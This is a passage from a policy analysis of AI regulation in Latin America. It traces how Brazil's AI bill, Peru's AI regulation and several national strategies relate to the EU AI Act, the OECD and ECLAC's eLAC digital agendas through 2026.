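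The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy group, counted twelve hearings between May and September of that year by a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani. Progress then stopped, and in June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur's report was still unfinished and that the bill depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

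Brazil's AI bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). By early December there was no news of a vote. If the deputies change the text, it must go back to the Senate.

### High-risk systems in four texts

The rules on high-risk systems show most clearly which documents a drafter could have used as a model.

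| Text | What counts as high-risk | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Listed uses, and safety parts of regulated products | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and a conformity check before sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |
| PL 2338/2023, as the Senate approved it | Listed uses, which regulators can extend | Impact assessment, documentation, testing and human oversight; rights to explanation and review | Up to 2% of Brazilian turnover, with a ceiling of 50 million reais |
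| Peru's regulation (2025) | Listed uses and a general clause | Notice to users and human oversight; impact assessment compulsory only for public bodies | No fines of its own |
| eLAC2024 (2022) | No such category | None | None |

A drafter working only from eLAC2024 would have had to invent the category, the list and the duties. The EU text had all three, and its draft was public a year before Brazil's jurists began work. From May 2023, Peru could also have used PL 2338 as a model, since it was detailed enough. If it did, that would have been a form of regional influence that did not depend on eLAC.

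### Did Europe supply the model?

There is strong evidence that Peru's regulation drew on the European Act. Observatorio Legislativo CELE, which tracks legislation in the region, concludes that the regulation broadly follows the Act's risk model. Like the Act, it treats credit scoring as high-risk unless the system detects financial fraud. Some of its wording is also so close to the Act's that it is unlikely to have been written independently. The clause on inferring emotions at work and in schools matches the Spanish version of the Act almost word for word, including an exception for medical and safety reasons, and the ban on predicting crime from someone's personality is nearly as close.

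The case for Brazil rests more on structure and timing. The jurists began work when the European proposal was the best-known draft AI law in the world, and they used the same risk-based design. Presno Linera (2023) argued in a Spanish law journal that the Act was having an effect outside Europe before the EU had finished it, and called this the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders.

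But both countries changed the provisions they borrowed, and the changes reflect domestic law and politics. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. Peru copied the wording but moved it to the high-risk list, so the practice is legal there under conditions. The crimes listed in Peru's exceptions for biometric identification include contract killing, extortion and illegal mining. Private firms in Peru can choose whether to assess the impact of a high-risk system, and the secretariat publicly recognizes those that do. The EU also requires assessments of the effect on fundamental rights mainly from public bodies. Unlike Peru, however, it requires private developers to show that their systems comply before selling them.

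Peru's government wanted to promote AI. In a thesis at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru, Montenegro Monteza (2025) contrasts Law 31814 and its regulation, which favour innovation and risk management, with more punitive bills and criminal-law reforms from Congress. In July 2023 the trade association ComexPerú (2023) argued that the government should implement Law 31814 rather than pass a separate law on AI in public security.

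Brazil's bill takes its penalty limits of 2% of turnover and 50 million reais from the country's 2018 data protection law, and they are far below Europe's. The bill's chapter on rights also builds on that law, which gave people a right to request a review of automated decisions. The data protection law itself draws heavily on Europe's, so some of the European influence may have arrived earlier. The passages on disinformation, social media and copyright changed because Brazilian parties and industries fought over them. The IAB, the institute of Brazilian lawyers, accepted the need for a law but warned that too much regulation could block innovation.

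The categories, and much of the wording in Peru, therefore come from Europe, and the definitions come from the OECD, while domestic politics explains how strict the rules are. Peru's regulation updates the 2019 definition of an AI system to match the OECD's 2023 revision and directs public bodies to promote compliance with the OECD's ethical principles on AI. The only other foreign sources of guidance on AI it names are the UN's development goals and international technical standards. Europe does not account for every ban, since the Brazilian Senate's text, approved nine months before Peru's regulation, prohibits autonomous killing and the EU Act does not.

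### Did eLAC prepare the officials?

eLAC could still have helped in a way that leaves no citation, by teaching officials enough about AI to choose sensibly among foreign models.

Peru is a better candidate than Brazil for eLAC influence. Marushka Chocobar, who headed the secretariat that supervises AI under Law 31814, spoke by video at the Montevideo conference in 2022, though Peru was not among the 13 countries that formally attended. Peru became a vice-chair of eLAC in November 2024, the same month its government opened the second consultation on the regulation. But Chocobar's panel was about digital government, and ECLAC's summary of it covers digital signatures, open data and online services without mentioning AI. In the rest of the conference record, speakers discussed AI mainly as a way to raise productivity.

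CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) describes a later and more suitable forum, a working group for technical debate on how to design AI policy. The group featured in a March 2024 meeting in Montevideo attended by delegates from 14 countries, according to ECLAC's *Delegates from 14 Countries in the Region and Other Actors Met* (2024). By then Peru had passed its law and PL 2338 had been in the Senate for ten months. Chile's science ministry was one of the group's coordinators, and Chile's government sent its own AI bill to Congress two months after the meeting. The group could have helped Peruvian officials with the regulation, but showing that it did would require an attendance list, comments on the draft or an official's own account.

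eLAC may have influenced the regulation's provision for a sandbox, since ECLAC's policy laboratory has worked on methods for sandboxes. But the idea could also have come from the EU Act, which provides for them, or from Colombia, which had planned some in 2019.

Jurists and senators wrote Brazil's AI bill, whereas eLAC mostly brought together ministries and regulators. The eleven Brazilians registered for the Montevideo conference came from the communications ministry, the telecommunications regulator, the foreign ministry, the presidency and a centre for internet statistics. None came from Congress or the data protection authority (ANPD). Legislators could attend, since Chile brought a senator, Ximena Órdenes. The ANPD sent someone to the next conference, in November 2024, but the Senate approved the bill just a month later, after more than a year of committee work.

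## New regional commitments and revised national strategies, 2024–2026

In November 2024, governments wrote AI regulation into the regional agenda for the first time. The eLAC2026 text that ECLAC prepared for the Santiago conference mentions artificial intelligence in seven of its 38 objectives, compared with one of 31 in eLAC2024. By then, Peru had an AI law and Chile's government had a bill in Congress. Brazil's Senate approved PL 2338/2023 the following month.

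### What governments agreed in eLAC2026

Objective 10 is to develop guidelines and regulations that put people's rights and well-being first, along with democracy, fairness and openness. These rules should make models secure and reduce bias, while also encouraging innovation and staying flexible enough to keep up with the technology. In the declaration they adopted alongside the agenda, ministers describe this as balancing "the protection of individuals against incentives for technological progress". The objective leaves the balance to each government, so a country with a strict law and a country with a voluntary code could both claim to have met it.

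The next three objectives are about using and developing AI. Under Objective 11, governments are to apply it in health, education, environmental protection and the main productive sectors, with an emphasis on local solutions. Objective 12 covers research, education and training. In Objective 13, they agreed to take part in global, regional and national initiatives on AI, particularly on talent, data, infrastructure and "national strategies and plans on artificial intelligence". No earlier eLAC agenda had mentioned national AI strategies, although Colombia had approved its first AI policy five years before. The strategies come last in the objective's list of subjects for collaboration, and no government promised to write one.

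Some of this may have come from the UN in New York. Its member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a general agreement on digital cooperation, less than seven weeks earlier. eLAC2026 cites the Compact in its opening paragraph, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, told the Santiago conference that it was the first universal agreement on AI. The Compact is therefore another possible source, besides eLAC, for any national text written after September 2024.

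Only one of the agenda's ten targets measures progress on AI. It aims to double the number of ILIA "pioneers" in the region to six. The cybersecurity target more directly counts countries with a national strategy, and aims to raise their number from 17 to 30. Governments could have counted AI strategies in the same way, but they chose a ranking that depends on many other factors.

### How ILIA scores governance

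According to CEPAL's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025. Executive Summary* (2025), ILIA has three dimensions (enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance) and sorts countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers. Governance makes up a quarter of the total score, according to the *Governance* page of the index's website, indicelatam.cl. A country could therefore become a pioneer largely because of its researchers, companies and infrastructure, even with weak rules or none. Progress towards the target would be weak evidence of whether governments were carrying out Objective 10.

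| Part of the governance score | What CENIA and ECLAC look at |
|---|---|
| Vision and institutions | The national AI strategy, public participation in writing it, and whether an institution is responsible for AI |
| International collaboration | Participation in ISO, the standards body, and in international committees |
| Regulation | AI bills and laws, data protection, cybersecurity, and ethics and sustainability |

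The national strategy is assessed in the most detail, with 18 items, including its age, whether the government has updated it, and its budget, road map, evaluation mechanisms and treatment of gender. AI legislation has only one item, "legal initiative", compared with five for cybersecurity.

A list like this could influence a ministry more than the eLAC objectives do. An official who wants a better score can see that an old strategy needs an update with a budget. ILIA was already ranking countries in 2023, early enough to affect the strategies that governments revised in 2024 and 2025. But the listed items are also ordinary features of a good plan, and the OECD had criticised several of the region's strategies for lacking them in 2022. A revised strategy with a budget is therefore not in itself evidence that ILIA had an effect.

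In the 2025 results, nine of the 19 countries had national AI strategies, but only a few had updated them, funded them or drawn up workable plans. Seven had no strategy. The other three are unaccounted for but may be among the countries that indicelatam.cl describes as making recent advances (Costa Rica and Cuba) or still working on an agenda (Panama and Venezuela).

Brazil, Chile and Uruguay stood out on governance, with robust strategies, coordinating bodies and serious public consultation. However, governance is only a quarter of the score, and the governance findings do not include a count of pioneers, so they do not show whether the region was any closer to having six.

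According to the index, 11 of the 19 countries had both an updated data protection law and a clearly defined authority to enforce it, and most had taken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as their main reference. The index's governance findings mention no similar role for eLAC, although ECLAC helps produce the index and eLAC2026 relies on it for its only AI target.

### Which Santiago Declaration?

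ILIA found that nearly all the countries signed "the Santiago Declaration", yet seven still lack an AI strategy, and investment in AI has grown significantly in only one. The index's website, indicelatam.cl, describes the danger as "symbolic compliance". The page doesn't date the declaration, so it could be either UNESCO's from 2023 or eLAC's from 2024.

The declaration mentioned in the finding is almost certainly UNESCO's. The finding lists it with the OECD's principles as an example of an international declaration on AI, which fits UNESCO's 2023 text better than the eLAC declaration, which covers everything from rural internet access to digital signatures. The word "signed" also fits UNESCO's better, since the eLAC conference adopted its declaration as a body. The number of countries does not help identify the declaration, because 22 members attended the eLAC conference and "nearly all"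 could describe either group.

The finding is therefore about the ethics summits and is not evidence that governments ignored eLAC. But it does give reason to expect less influence from eLAC. Two years after many of the same governments signed a declaration devoted to AI, seven countries had no strategy. A general digital agenda with no call for a strategy is unlikely to have had more effect.

### The working group, the training and the laboratory

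One of eLAC's four working groups now deals with AI, according to slides from CEPAL (2026). The others deal with the digital economy, meaningful connectivity and the Caribbean. The slides also list two schools of digital transformation, one for Latin America and one for the Caribbean. They list studies of AI ecosystems, the AI value chain and "data embassies", which store a country's data abroad under that country's own law.

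CEPAL lists high-level dialogues under the EU's Digital Alliance with the region alongside the working groups. A European Commission director also spoke at the Santiago conference, where panellists said the dialogues had identified openings for cooperation. These links do not establish that the EU supports the AI group in particular, or that EU officials contribute to the group's advice. But they make it harder to treat eLAC and Europe as rival sources of influence, because a Latin American official could learn about the EU AI Act at an eLAC meeting, and eLAC would then have helped to spread the EU's rules without writing them.

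ECLAC's *Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* records that the commission launched the policy laboratory on the first day of the Santiago conference. That was late, six months after Chile's bill went to Congress, but the laboratory could still help governments carry out policies they have already adopted, since its purpose includes supporting implementation as well as research and design.

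### Three revised policies

Chile's government sent its AI bill to Congress in May 2024, six months before ministers adopted eLAC2026, so Objective 10 cannot explain the decision to propose a law. The government also updated its 2021 policy in 2024.

Chile does meet the criterion of shared officials. Its science ministry helped coordinate eLAC's AI working group, and the minister, Aisén Etcheverry, sat on the Santiago conference's panel on governance and AI. But that panel came after the bill, and the group met in March 2024, so shortly before the bill that much of it must already have been drafted. Chile probably contributed more to the group than it learned from it.

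Of the three countries, only Colombia has a policy that clearly came late enough that eLAC2026 could have influenced it. Its second AI policy, CONPES 4144, dates from February 2025, three months after the Santiago conference.

But CONPES 4144 builds on CONPES 3975, in which Colombia had already planned an ethical framework and AI research in 2019, so neither idea had to come from Objectives 10 and 12. Three months is also a short time to negotiate a national policy among ministries, so officials had probably settled much of it before eLAC2026 was final.

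The makeup of Colombia's delegation to Santiago gives limited support to the idea that the country took ideas home from the conference. ECLAC's report of the conference lists nine Colombians: the ICT minister, Mauricio Lizcano, three of his officials, a telecommunications regulator, an adviser from the Presidency and three diplomats. The ICT ministry and the Presidency had worked on the 2019 policy with the National Planning Department, which sent no one.

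Uruguay's new AI strategy covers 2024 to 2030, so officials probably prepared it at about the same time as governments prepared eLAC2026. The timing is therefore not evidence that either text was the source of the other.

AGESIC, which wrote Uruguay's first AI strategy, was coordinating eLAC in those years, so Uruguay had the best opportunity of the three for influence through shared officials. But the case is hard to interpret because ideas could have moved from eLAC to Uruguay, from Uruguay to eLAC, or into both texts from the OECD and UNESCO.

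It remains unclear whether the national strategies of Chile, Colombia and Uruguay cite eLAC, and whether other sources better explain the Chilean and Uruguayan strategies. Colombia's strategy more likely drew on the government's own earlier policy than on eLAC2026.

### Did the chairs shape the agenda?

Uruguay and Chile were well placed to influence eLAC2026. Uruguay chaired the Presiding Officers from 2022 to 2024, while governments were preparing eLAC2026, and the conference formally recognised its leadership and its coordination of the agenda. In her progress report to the conference, Virginia Pardo mentioned a new committee to assess how far governments had carried out the agenda. Rodrigo Goñi, a Uruguayan member of parliament, spoke on the same AI panel as Etcheverry. Chile became chair only when the conference met, so its advantage in shaping eLAC2026 came from hosting the conference.

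The text itself shows few signs that either country used these opportunities. Objective 10's call for regulations suited Chile, whose government already had an AI bill in Congress, but it also suited Peru and Brazil, and its wording is too general to trace to any one country. In the Santiago conference's declaration, ministers also thanked companies, civil society, technical experts and development banks for their part in the drafting, so a chair was one of many contributors.

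The ILIA target is the best evidence of a national contribution. It made the index's ranking the region's official measure of progress on AI, and CENIA, which leads work on the index, is a Chilean centre. But ECLAC co-produces the index and is also eLAC's secretariat, so it could have proposed ILIA without Chile's help.

### eLAC2028

Governments adopted the next agenda, renamed the Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda, in São Paulo on 2 December 2026. It has 36 objectives, two fewer than eLAC2026. According to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, the objectives are meant to build the capacity and conditions for AI infrastructure and to deal with the economic and social changes AI is causing.

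Digital sovereignty has become central to the agenda. The phrase appears once in eLAC2026, at the end of Objective 19, as a reason for countries to develop their computing capacity. In São Paulo it was the subject of one of the conference's eight sessions, and TeleSemana reports that it is the regional priority of the new agenda.

Marco Llinás of ECLAC described sovereignty as a matter of bargaining power. He said countries should know what they are getting when they buy technology and have several suppliers rather than depend on one. Cheap, clean energy makes the region attractive for data centres, but Llinás said countries should have some control over how the data is managed, not merely provide the land. He thought Latin America could become a power in applications that raise productivity, for example in farming, and did not need to compete at every stage of the AI industry. He also thought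 governments could cooperate on shared computing networks.

This emphasis differs from that of Objective 10, which was about how governments should limit and guide AI. Regulation was still part of the discussion in São Paulo, with separate sessions on AI governance and on AI and democracy, according to Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026). But ECLAC's position paper for the conference, on moving "from connecting to transforming", is about how the region can keep more of the value that AI creates. Press accounts of the adopted agenda concentrate on infrastructure, industry and dependence on foreign suppliers, and do not mention a new commitment to AI laws. That is not enough to show that governments weakened or dropped Objective 10.

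ECLAC also presented a follow-up report on eLAC2026 that, according to its title, provides the "bases" for eLAC2028. If the report helped set the priorities for 2028, ECLAC played a larger part in the shift towards sovereignty than its role as secretariat suggests.

Brazil is the other possible source of that shift. Its science ministry organised the São Paulo conference with ECLAC, and Brazil had known since November 2024 that it would host. Brazil now chairs eLAC while PL 2338 is pending in the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate settled the risk categories and penalties in its version of the bill two years before ministers met in São Paulo, so eLAC2028 could influence only the changes that legislators make from now on.
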